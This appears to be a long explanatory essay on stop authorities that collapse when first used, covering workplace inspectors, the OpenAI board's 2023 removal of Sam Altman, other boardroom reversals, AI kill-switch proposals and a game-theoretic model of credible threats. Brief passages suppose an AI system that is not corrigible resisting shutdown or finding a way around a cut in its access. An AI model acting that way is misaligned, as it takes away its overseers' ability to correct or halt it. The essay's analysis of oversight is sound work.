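# Stop authorities that collapse on first use and how to test them beforehand

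## What a stop authority is and what counts as a collapse

A stop authority is a recognised legal or technical power to halt a person, project, organisation or machine. A board of directors has one over the chief executive it can dismiss. So does a safety inspector who can close a workplace, or anyone standing beside an escalator's stop button. Some of these powers are used every day, but others go unused for decades, and the people who hold them can only guess what would happen if they tried to use them.

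A few stop authorities suffer a *first-use collapse*. The first serious order stops the activity, but then investors, staff, customers or politicians react, and within days the activity resumes, although nobody has dealt with the problem behind the order. The example most people will know is the OpenAI board's removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which lasted less than a week.

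### The parts of a stop

Every stop authority has a *holder*, who may order the stop, and a *target*, the person or thing that has to stop. It also has a *trigger*, the event or evidence that justifies the order, and an *executor*, who carries the order out. Somebody can reverse the order, whether or not any rule names them.

An escalator is about the simplest case, because one passer-by is both holder and executor, but it can still fail. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) describes how riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes in February 2026, although the marked stop button was right beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

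In larger systems, different people hold the parts of a stop authority. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. California reduced this separation at oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's plant in Richmond. Any refinery employee in the state may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

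Triggers can be loose or exact. An inspector's opinion that people are at risk is a loose one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes using measurable levels of AI capability, such as the ability to replicate autonomously, as more exact triggers that would require a response such as halting development. Somebody still has to recognise the trigger. In 2014, a gas release killed four workers at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas. Perez notes that alarms sounded in the control room, but the staff put them down to a familiar problem with the pipework.

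The executor gets less attention than the holder and probably deserves more. In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), a briefing from a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji call whoever has technical control over a shutdown mechanism the "intervention owner", and point out that this may not be the AI system's developer. An order might have to go to a network operator or the owner of a data centre instead. In *Building an Off Switch for AI* (2023), the economist Hadfield suggested spreading the job much more widely, through a national register of the most capable AI models and a law against buying or selling any unregistered model. A government could then stop a model by striking it off the register, and every bank or customer that checked the register would help enforce the order.

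Rules usually name one way to get a stop order reversed and omit the others. In Britain, an employer can appeal to an employment tribunal against an inspector's order to stop work. *Types of notice*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace-safety regulator, explains that the appeal does not automatically suspend the order. The employer can, however, ask the tribunal to suspend it. An owner who can phone a minister may be able to get the order reversed more quickly outside this formal process.

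### Boards, switches, laws and machines

In a company, the board is the holder and the chief executive is often the target. The executors are the officers, lawyers and staff who have to stop taking the chief executive's orders, and they may refuse. Soon after the OpenAI affair, Hadfield repeated the columnist Ezra Klein's conclusion that a non-profit board acting as an off switch is "a bit of a paper tiger" when billions of dollars are on the other side.

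AI shutdown systems halt a model or the software around it by technical means, such as cutting its network access or disconnecting its chips. Much of the worry is about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Perez points out that such a model only produces output, and an ordinary program turns that output into actions, so people can halt the whole system by revoking the program's passwords and closing its accounts, whatever the model produces. It is less certain how well this would work against a capable system. AI companies are already building shutdown systems, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

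Emergency laws make a government the holder. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to take two models offline, and members of Congress want a power made for the purpose. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. That company would be the executor, though it would presumably rather keep selling the target. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it unclear who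 can order a shutdown (the holder), what it shuts off (the target) and when it is justified (the trigger).

The remaining setting, the shutdown of AI systems, is mostly theoretical. An AI system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown without trying to prevent them or to bring them about. When a board or a government orders a stop, much of the reaction comes from people around the target, but an AI system that was not corrigible could react on its own.

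### Three conditions for a collapse

A stop counts as a first-use collapse when all of these are true:

1. The stop ends soon after the holder invokes it.
2. The reaction to the stop is what ends it.
3. Nobody has answered the reason for the stop.

"Soon" has no exact length, but a decent test is whether the stop lasted long enough for anyone to do what it was for, such as repairing the machine or finishing the investigation. The reason for a stop is "answered" when someone removes the hazard, or shows that it was never there or did not justify the stop. They must show this to a body whose job is to weigh the evidence. An owner who talks only about what the stop is costing has not answered the reason for it.

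A collapse often also weakens the power to stop, because someone rewrites the rule or replaces the holder, or because the next holder remembers what happened last time. This weakening isn't part of the definition, since a stop can collapse and leave the power behind it intact.

### The inspector and the solvent factory

An invented case illustrates the conditions. On Monday an inspector visits a solvent factory and finds that a reactor's relief valves, which should open before the pressure gets dangerous, are stuck. She orders the plant to close, and it does. The owner tells the newspapers that four hundred jobs are at risk and tells the minister that the next factory will be built abroad. On Thursday the minister pressures the chief inspector, who withdraws the order. On Friday the reactor starts up with the same valves. A month later a new rule requires a minister's signature for any closure.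 This is a first-use collapse, and the new rule also reduces the inspectors' power to close plants.

Suppose instead that the owner has to lobby for six years before a minister gives in, and the plant stands idle all that time. The reaction to the stop still ended it, and the valves are still stuck. But the reactor could not hurt anybody for six years, so the power worked the first time the inspector used it.

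Or suppose the owner grumbles but complies, and the order runs out on Thursday because the law limits such orders to three days. The US Clean Air Act has a similar limit. Where a lawsuit is impracticable, it lets the environmental regulator issue its own order, but for no more than sixty days. Three days may be a foolish limit for stuck valves, but the inspector's order expired without anyone pressuring her, so it did not collapse. It would have collapsed if she had meant to renew it and the minister had talked her out of it.

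Suppose instead that the owner makes the same fuss while fitters replace the valves. The inspector tests the new valves on Thursday and lets the plant reopen on Friday. Pressure may well have sped things up, but this is how a stop should end. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX ended the same way on a much larger scale. The US aviation regulator banned the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after two crashes. By Perez's account, it lifted the ban in November 2020 only after specifying the corrective action that every aircraft needed before flying again.

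The inspector might also be wrong. In April 2013, inspectors decided that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck on Chevron's North Sea installation unsafe, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron had the metalwork tested that July, and all of it passed the strength test except one panel, which the inspection itself had damaged. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that a tribunal may consider such later evidence, and should modify or cancel a notice if there was no risk at the time. The court added that this does not imply criticism of the inspector, who often has to decide urgently and without full information. A successful appeal of this kind answers the reason for the stop by showing that it was mistaken.

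In two further versions, there is no stop to undo. In the first, the inspector orders the power off, but the main switch has rusted solid and the reactor keeps running. Engineers call this a *failure on demand*, meaning that the mechanism does not work when someone calls on it. In the second, no inspector has closed a plant in thirty years, so nobody knows whether the authority to close one would work.

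Real cases are harder to classify. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. An offshore services company sued, and a federal judge blocked the order within weeks, faulting the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The first order was probably not a collapse, although it ended quickly and the industry's lawsuit was plainly a reaction to it. The judge weighed the evidence and found it too thin for a blanket ban, which looks like an answer to the reason for the order, though the department clearly did not accept it. A reader who thinks the judge missed the point could fairly disagree and call it a collapse. The department kept its power to halt drilling, since an appeal court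 held that the injunction bound only the order it named.

### A reversal can be right, and famous cases mislead

A stop authority can collapse even when its holder was wrong to use it. Stops do harm. Perez reports that after the drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Even the emergency stop on an escalator can injure riders. A board might dismiss a good chief executive for bad reasons, and the people who force a reversal might be correct that the reasons were bad without having examined them. The reversal would still be a collapse, because pressure settled the matter while it was an open question whether the dismissal was justified. The problem is that the same pressure would have reversed the decision even if the board had been right.

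The well-known collapses are also a poor sample, because a dismissal that sticks gets only brief news coverage. Perez faced a similar problem when coding 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them, but the database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that quietly averted the harm was less likely to be included. For the same reason, we can't use the share of famous stops that collapsed to estimate the chance that the next one will.

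British workplace inspectors give some idea of what the missing cases look like. Hansard (1984), the official record of the UK Parliament, reports that they issued 110,040 notices from 1975 to 1982, the first years of their modern powers. Of these, 24,814 prohibited an activity and the rest demanded improvements. Employers appealed 868 times and won 47 of those appeals. The figures do not separate appeals by type of notice, but even if all 47 had concerned prohibitions, more than 99.8 percent of the prohibitions would have survived. Employers withdrew 300 of the 422 appeals from 1976 to 1980, while tribunals dismissed 94 and upheld 28 (Hansard 1983). Inspectors still use the power routinely, and issued about 1,200 prohibitions in the year to March 2025, according to HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025).

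These figures count appeals, so they would miss an order that an inspector dropped after a telephone call or never dared to write. Many of the targets were presumably ordinary employers without access to a minister, so the figures are little guide to a power that its holder uses once, against someone powerful. They are evidence against the idea that stop authorities, or new ones in particular, are fragile by nature. In 1975, the first year on record, inspectors issued 2,450 prohibitions and employers won no appeals.

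### Four questions to ask of any stop

A collapse is only one of the ways a stop can go wrong, and it comes late. Four questions separate the possibilities:

1. Can the holder give the order?
2. Will the executor carry it out?
3. Will the target obey?
4. Will the stop last?

The American inspector who needs a court cannot give the order alone. With the rusted switch, the executor is willing but cannot carry out the order. The owner who restarts the reactor at night is a target that does not obey. In the solvent factory, the order was given, carried out and obeyed, and the inspector failed only because the stop did not last. It can be hard to tell the executor from the target in a factory, since the manager who shuts the valves works for the firm that the order is aimed at. The two are easier to tell apart with an AI system, where a company might cut off a model's access exactly as ordered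 and the system might still find a way around the cut.

The answers also affect one another. A plant manager who expects the minister to overturn the order by Friday has reason to comply slowly on Tuesday, so doubt about whether a stop will last can keep it from starting.

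## Legal power and actual power: the OpenAI board in November 2023

A board can have every legal power it needs and still be unable to enforce its decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Formal authority may come from ownership, a contract or a company's charter. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over many boards that in practice do what top executives want.

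In their model, the gap comes from information. Take a board and its chief executive, choosing among projects that at first look alike. The board finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the chief executive does so with probability e. An informed board picks its own favourite, which is worth B. An uninformed board accepts whatever an informed chief executive proposes, since choosing blindly would be worse, and on average it gets only a fraction α of B. The fraction is larger the more the two want the same things. The board's expected payoff is

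E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is what it costs the board to inform itself. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the board makes its own choice 20 percent of the time and rubber-stamps the chief executive's choice 72 percent of the time. (In the other 8 percent nobody knows anything and nothing happens.) The board has the formal authority throughout.

Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out resignation because the superior never makes a choice that leaves the subordinate worse off than doing nothing. Quitting matters when the superior's preferred project would hurt the subordinate badly, and dismissal is an especially clear example. They also quote an older definition by Herbert Simon that fits a dismissal better. Under it, a boss has authority only so far as the worker permits the boss to choose, within the worker's "area of acceptance". OpenAI's directors had struggled for years to get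 information, and when they acted on what they had, they found that their decision was well outside their staff's area of acceptance.

### The board's powers on paper

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and later added a for-profit company to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled that company. Its bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a meeting. In November 2023 there were six directors, so four votes were enough. Three of the directors worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

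Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft had an effective veto over mergers and changes of structure. But the directors dismissed the chief executive without asking Microsoft's permission, and nothing suggests they needed it.

Much of the evidence about what followed comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed the claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Most of the people involved testified under oath, although the case did not depend on whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

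According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on executives keeping the board informed. She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. By 2023, McCauley said, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". In the model's terms, E was low and the board was losing confidence in α.

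In sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever described a 52-page memo he wrote at the outside directors' request. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it unfeasible until several directors left and the board's majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

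### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that night. On Friday she rang Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, ten to fifteen minutes before the directors told Altman at noon Pacific time. The public announcement went up immediately. According to Fortune (2023), the stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The announcement included no example of this.

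The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours. So did head of research Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary for Altman and anyone who followed him, with papers ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated the cost of taking on the whole team at roughly $25 billion, a figure Nadella confirmed in a deposition. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at trial Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion.

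That weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival laboratory whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate a return. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the company's third chief executive since Friday morning. It also issued a statement standing by its decision, but Murati told Nadella she would not sign it. That night Nadella (2023) said in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI and was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

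On Monday, staff threatened in a letter to quit and join the Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors resigned. More than 750 of roughly 770 employees signed within days, and Murati's name came first, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

By Tuesday the argument was about who would sit on the next board. Altman and the Microsoft executives discussed candidates by text message. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, which drew on an unredacted copy of the messages, reports that when Altman asked about Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, Scott answered "strong, strong no". Altman then proposed a board of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. OpenAI announced his return that night. Toner,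 McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their seats back.

### Why the board could not hold out

Many people at the time attributed the reversal to the board's silence about its reasons. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported Nadella's testimony that he could not get clear answers from the directors, and that he described the whole affair as "amateur city". An employee who read Friday's announcement could not tell whether the dismissal was based on a serious finding or a personal quarrel. The staff letter complained about the process of the dismissal, as one would expect from people who had not heard the grounds for it.

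But the two people who knew the board's reasons best changed sides as well. Sutskever had written the memo, and Murati had supplied most of its evidence. Early on Monday she texted Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons". Hours later, she and Sutskever both signed the letter. So knowing the reasons was not enough to keep someone on the board's side once the company seemed to be falling apart. Knowing them might still have helped on Friday afternoon, before anyone had promised to resign. The board's difficulty was that its best evidence came from Murati, who, Toner testified, seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had influenced the decision.

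This suggests that the lack of preparation mattered more than the silence. The board relied on Murati to carry out its decision, but gave her less than a day's notice and apparently did not find out whether she would defend the dismissal. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, while the board was counting on her to legitimize it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that her own position would decide the outcome.

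The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board and reached a similar view of the process. According to the summary OpenAI published, the old board had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

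The directors had a decent reason to hurry. If Sutskever was right about Altman, a warning would have given Altman time to stop the vote, and a long internal inquiry would have alerted him. The board probably had to act in secret to remove him at all. But the need for secrecy does not explain why the directors had not settled on a successor, prepared a fuller statement for Friday evening or planned how to handle their largest investor. They could have briefed that investor at noon as easily as Murati did at 11:45.

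The staff had a financial reason to care who won. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate, meant to cover pay and unvested shares, comes to more than $30 million per employee, though presumably very unevenly spread. Sums that large very likely had some effect, but the evidence that equity was the main cause is circumstantial. Sutskever, who had a stake, testified that on the Saturday he was not worried about losing it. The known testimony also does not distinguish employees who wanted their money from those who liked Altman or just wanted the laboratory to survive. Some employees could also have signed because they feared their colleagues' disapproval once most of the office had signed.

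Without Microsoft's offer, an employee who resigned in protest might have given up a fortune in equity. Because Microsoft was willing to match their shares, hundreds of people could threaten to leave together and lose little, which made the threat easy to believe. The timing supports this, since Nadella announced the offer on Sunday night and Monday's letter cited it. But the resignations and promises to resign had begun on Friday, before Microsoft had a subsidiary to offer, so Microsoft seems to have greatly strengthened a revolt that was already under way. Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement, and said in a deposition that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing". He worried that they would otherwise go to a competitor.

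### Whether the dismissal was a mistake

Altman's supporters offer a simpler explanation, that the board made a bad decision and people noticed. On the evidence, the case against Altman was at least underdeveloped. Sutskever admitted that he had not spoken to several witnesses named in his own memo, because "it didn't occur to me". He also conceded that the memo's claim about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model had gone through a safety review was secondhand. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that the board had not retrieved Altman's or Brockman's personnel files or let either of them give their side. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

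WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the dismissal arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may dismiss a chief executive in many situations where it does not have to, and WilmerHale found that this was one of them, so the last phrase does not acquit Altman, though some people read it that way. WilmerHale also found that the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. Taylor, by then the board's chair, told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith" (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

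The review's independence is questionable because Taylor and Summers, who chose the firm (OpenAI, 2023), both owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. The company also published only a summary. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, took a harder line than WilmerHale, saying that a non-profit board cannot accept a chief executive who withholds reliable information, or one who skips a safety review and misleads people about it. But he was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts, and Sutskever's testimony shows that the claim about the safety review was uncertain.

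Whether this was a first-use collapse depends more on the order of events than on the review's verdict. OpenAI rehired Altman on 21 November. Its new board hired WilmerHale on 8 December, and the findings came out the following March. The dismissal was therefore reversed before anyone assigned to weigh the evidence had done so. The board said it dismissed Altman because it could not trust what he told it, but the decision was reversed because OpenAI faced a mass departure of staff. The case meets all three conditions for a first-use collapse, even if the directors were wrong about Altman.

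### What the reversal saved and what it cost

The best argument for giving in, which has little to do with Altman's honesty, is that holding firm would have left the non-profit with legal power over an organisation with hardly anyone in it. Altman, Brockman and most of the researchers would have gone to Microsoft, an ordinary company with shareholders, and carried on with much the same work. A director who cared only about the safe development of AI could reasonably prefer a weakened board at a working OpenAI to that outcome.

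Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her reply shocked people, but it contains a serious idea. OpenAI's mission was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and a board with that duty must be able to imagine circumstances in which fulfilling it means closing the company. Otherwise the staff can veto any decision by threatening to leave. Sutskever said he could imagine such extreme circumstances, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he later voted for Altman's return.

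The way the next board was chosen is harder to defend. Altman, the target of the stop, proposed the people who would supervise him, and Microsoft, which had offered him a job, screened the candidates. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, worried in the messages that Altman's "future would be decided by Larry", meaning Summers, and called it "too risky". Altman accepted Summers anyway, along with an investigation, so he did not get everything he wanted. But three of the four directors who had voted against him were gone. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

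The episode also showed everyone, including future directors, that the board had formal authority but little real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms. The board kept the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, and OpenAI has since reorganised the structure around that right. But any director thinking of using it again would remember what happened to Toner and McCauley.

### Virginia and Market Basket

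Two older cases suggest that a removal can collapse even when the organization has neither a very rich partner nor very valuable staff, two of the features that made OpenAI unusual.

In June 2012 the University of Virginia announced that its president, Teresa Sullivan, would step down after less than two years. Helen Dragas, who headed the governing board, had won members' support one by one, without a full board meeting, and the public explanation vaguely cited differences of philosophy. Professors passed a vote of no confidence in the board, crowds gathered on the lawn, and the dean whom the board had picked as interim president suspended his acceptance. The state's governor then threatened to ask for every member's resignation if the board did not settle the matter. On 26 June, sixteen days after the announcement, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan. It reversed itself even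 though, unlike at OpenAI, nobody had shares to lose and no other employer was offering to hire the whole staff.

Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, was owned by two feuding branches of the Demoulas family. In June 2014 the board, which one branch controlled, dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, who came from the other. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, shelves emptied, and customers shopped elsewhere in support. Most of these workers stopped the business from running without resigning. In late August the controlling branch agreed to sell its 50.5 percent stake to Demoulas's side for more than $1.5 billion, and he went back to work. The board's authority took two months to collapse, which is slow, and the owners who gave in were well paid for their stake, but the protest ended the dismissal without anyone ruling on the board's complaints.

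In these cases, as at OpenAI, the organisation could not quickly replace its workforce, the workforce wanted the old leader back, and the leader was available to return. The shares and the Microsoft offer probably made OpenAI's reversal faster, but a board can lose this kind of dispute without them.

Demoulas's second removal did not set off a mass walkout like the one in 2014. His three sisters had backed him then, but by 2025 they held a majority of the company and had fallen out with him over how he ran it. In May the board put him on paid leave, along with two of his children and several other executives, and opened an investigation into whether he was planning another work stoppage. The stores stayed open and stocked through the summer, and the board dismissed him in September after mediation failed.

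Several things had changed. The board began with a suspension, which gave staff and customers more than three months to see that the shops still worked without him. Along with him, it removed some of the people most likely to organise a protest. It could also cite an investigation, whereas OpenAI's directors offered only a sentence about candour. And the majority owners evidently preferred a fight to a sale. One firm and two attempts are too few to show which of these mattered most, and some of the difference may be that workers were eleven years older and less willing to risk their jobs for the same man.

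The suspension is the easiest of these steps for another board to copy. OpenAI's directors could have put Altman on leave while a law firm investigated, with Murati in charge and the share sale formally unaffected. Altman might have rallied the staff anyway, and Microsoft might have made the same offer. But the directors would have been asking employees to wait for an answer, which is much easier to accept than a dismissal that nobody would explain.

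## When a threat to stop is believable

OpenAI's staff bet that the directors would take Altman back rather than lose the company, and they were right. The target of any stop can make the same bet, and will win it unless the stop is a *credible threat*, meaning one the target believes because the holder would be better off carrying it out than backing down. A short game shows what makes a threat credible.

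### A game in three moves

The holder moves first and either orders the stop or does nothing. If the holder orders it, the target complies or resists. If the target resists, the holder either enforces the stop or backs down.

Let the stop be worth B to the holder. Holding firm against resistance costs C, which might include strikes, lawsuits and lost investors. Backing down costs F, mostly in embarrassment and lost authority. Doing nothing is worth zero. A holder who meets resistance therefore gets B − C by holding firm and −F by backing down, and holds firm only if

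B − C > −F

which is the same as saying that C must be less than B + F.

Game theorists solve such games from the last move backwards, because each player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do next. If B = 10, C = 18 and F = 4, then once the target resists, the holder ends at −8 by holding firm and at −4 by backing down, so it backs down. The target can predict this, so it resists. The holder can predict the resistance, and since ordering the stop would leave it at −4 and doing nothing would leave it at 0, its power is never worth using, even though it is valid.

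If C falls to 12, holding firm gives −2, which is still better than −4, so the holder would hold firm. A target that expects to lose the fight complies at once, so the holder gets the full 10 without incurring the 12.

In this second case, the holder would lose more in the fight than the stop is worth. A holder who looked only at B and C would give up, but the loss from backing down, F, makes the threat believable. If F were zero, the threat would be empty for any C above 10. Holders can try to raise F, for instance by publicly promising never to yield, but this works only if breaking the promise would really hurt them. A rule that imposes the stop automatically goes further, because the holder no longer makes the final decision.

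Targets and their allies can change C in the same way, as Microsoft did when it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. Governments face a similar problem. Levinson (2011) asks how a political community can credibly commit to not bailing out reckless banks. The promise is easy to make in good times, but once the banks are failing, a rescue may look cheaper than letting them fail.

### Why the first use is the most contested

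So far both sides have known C. Suppose instead that the target has to guess whether it is 12 or 18. Complying costs the target 6. Resisting costs it 2 however the fight ends, so a target that resists and loses pays 8. If q is the probability that the holder will hold firm, resisting costs the target on average

2 + 6q

This is less than 6 whenever q is below two-thirds. A target that thinks the holder is as likely to back down as to stand firm will fight.

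Before the first use, the target has little evidence for estimating q. If the holder holds firm, later targets learn that C is 12, and they comply. If the holder backs down, they learn that C is 18, and a sensible holder stops giving orders. Either way, the open fight happens at the first use, when the two sides can still disagree about who would win. In practice, C changes from case to case, so later targets learn less than this simple version implies, but they still have more evidence than the first target did.

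The holder may also be guessing. Someone who knew they would back down would not normally give the order, so giving it is weak evidence that the holder will stand firm. This evidence is misleading when the holder has misjudged C, as OpenAI's directors apparently had.

A holder who expects to use the power many times has more to lose by folding, because every later target will hear about it. If that adds 5 to F, making it 9, even the holder with C = 18 holds firm, because −8 is better than −9. This may partly explain why British workplace inspectors had so little trouble with their new powers in 1975. A reputation for folding would undermine an inspectorate that issues thousands of prohibitions a year, and employers know that. A board that dismisses a chief executive once in a decade has much less to lose from such a reputation, because it will rarely use the power again.

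### Powers too drastic to use

Holding firm is also harder when the stop is drastic. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite observed that many regulators' only effective power is to suspend or revoke a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so severe that the public and politicians will accept it only for extraordinary offences. A station that commits an ordinary offence knows this and can ignore the regulator. A harsher law can therefore weaken regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite compared this to juries who refuse to convict when the penalty is death, and to police officers who decline to arrest drunk drivers when prison is mandatory.

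Their remedy was an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator starts with persuasion, which forms the wide base because most enforcement happens there. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. Near the top, it temporarily shuts the plant or suspends the licence, and at the top it revokes the licence permanently. The regulator moves up when the firm refuses to cooperate and back down when the firm reforms, a strategy known as tit for tat.

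In the game, C is low enough on the lower steps for the regulator to hold firm. Suppose a fine is worth 3 to the regulator, but defending it takes away 4 and withdrawing it would mean a loss of 2. The regulator defends the fine, because doing so leaves it at −1 rather than −2, although it might never dare to close the plant over the same offence. A firm that has watched the regulator defend several fines also has some evidence of how it would act on the higher steps. The pyramid also makes stalling less attractive. A firm that can negotiate a cheaper deal by stalling has good reason to do so, unless delay brings the next penalty.

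*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years. The evidence for it is weaker than that reputation suggests. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on fieldwork in nursing homes and mines, and on a study that sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law. One group, the "benign big guns", had powers such as taking over banks or halting production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them and rarely prosecuted anyone. That fits the theory that a big enough threat makes gentle methods work, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals. An agency that never uses its power because firms behave well has the same enforcement record as one that is afraid to use it.

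Regulators may not have to start at the bottom of the pyramid. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes energy-efficiency regulators who began strictly and became more flexible once they had learned how firms behaved and how they planned to comply. This approach has some appeal for a new stop authority, because the holder settles doubts about its firmness early, while the cases are presumably still small.

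The approach has limits. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask what such theories offer regulators who are short of resources, and climbing a pyramid firm by firm takes a lot of staff time. Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, narrows the theory by arguing that its empirical claims can be false when the sanction at the top is violent. The 1992 book conceded that persuasion fails in a single encounter with a firm that cares only about profit, because there is no second round in which to punish it. It also reported inspectors' stories of nursing-home owners who so resented being told what to do that they let the regulator close them. Threats don't work on people like that, so the regulator needs a power that actually stops them.

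The most serious limit for stop authorities is time. A warning letter is too slow when a reactor's relief valves are stuck. In an emergency, the lower steps have to be smaller stops, such as closing one reactor out of five or suspending someone for a week, so that the danger ends while the argument continues. Market Basket's board did something like this in 2025, when it put its chief executive on leave months before dismissing him.

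### Powers lost through disuse

A holder who avoids every fight runs the opposite risk of losing the power through disuse. Adrian Vermeule of Harvard Law School named this risk in the title of his 2012 article, *The Atrophy of Constitutional Powers*. The British monarch, for example, still has the right to refuse a bill that Parliament has passed, but no monarch has used it since 1708, and a refusal today would set off a constitutional crisis.

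When a power goes unused for a long time, its targets never see anyone hold firm, so their estimate of q falls. C rises, because people plan on the assumption that the power will not be used and will be angrier if someone uses it again. In time, leaving the power unused may become a duty. Vermeule's *Conventions in Court* describes constitutional conventions as unwritten but obligatory customs, and a habit of not using a power can become one.

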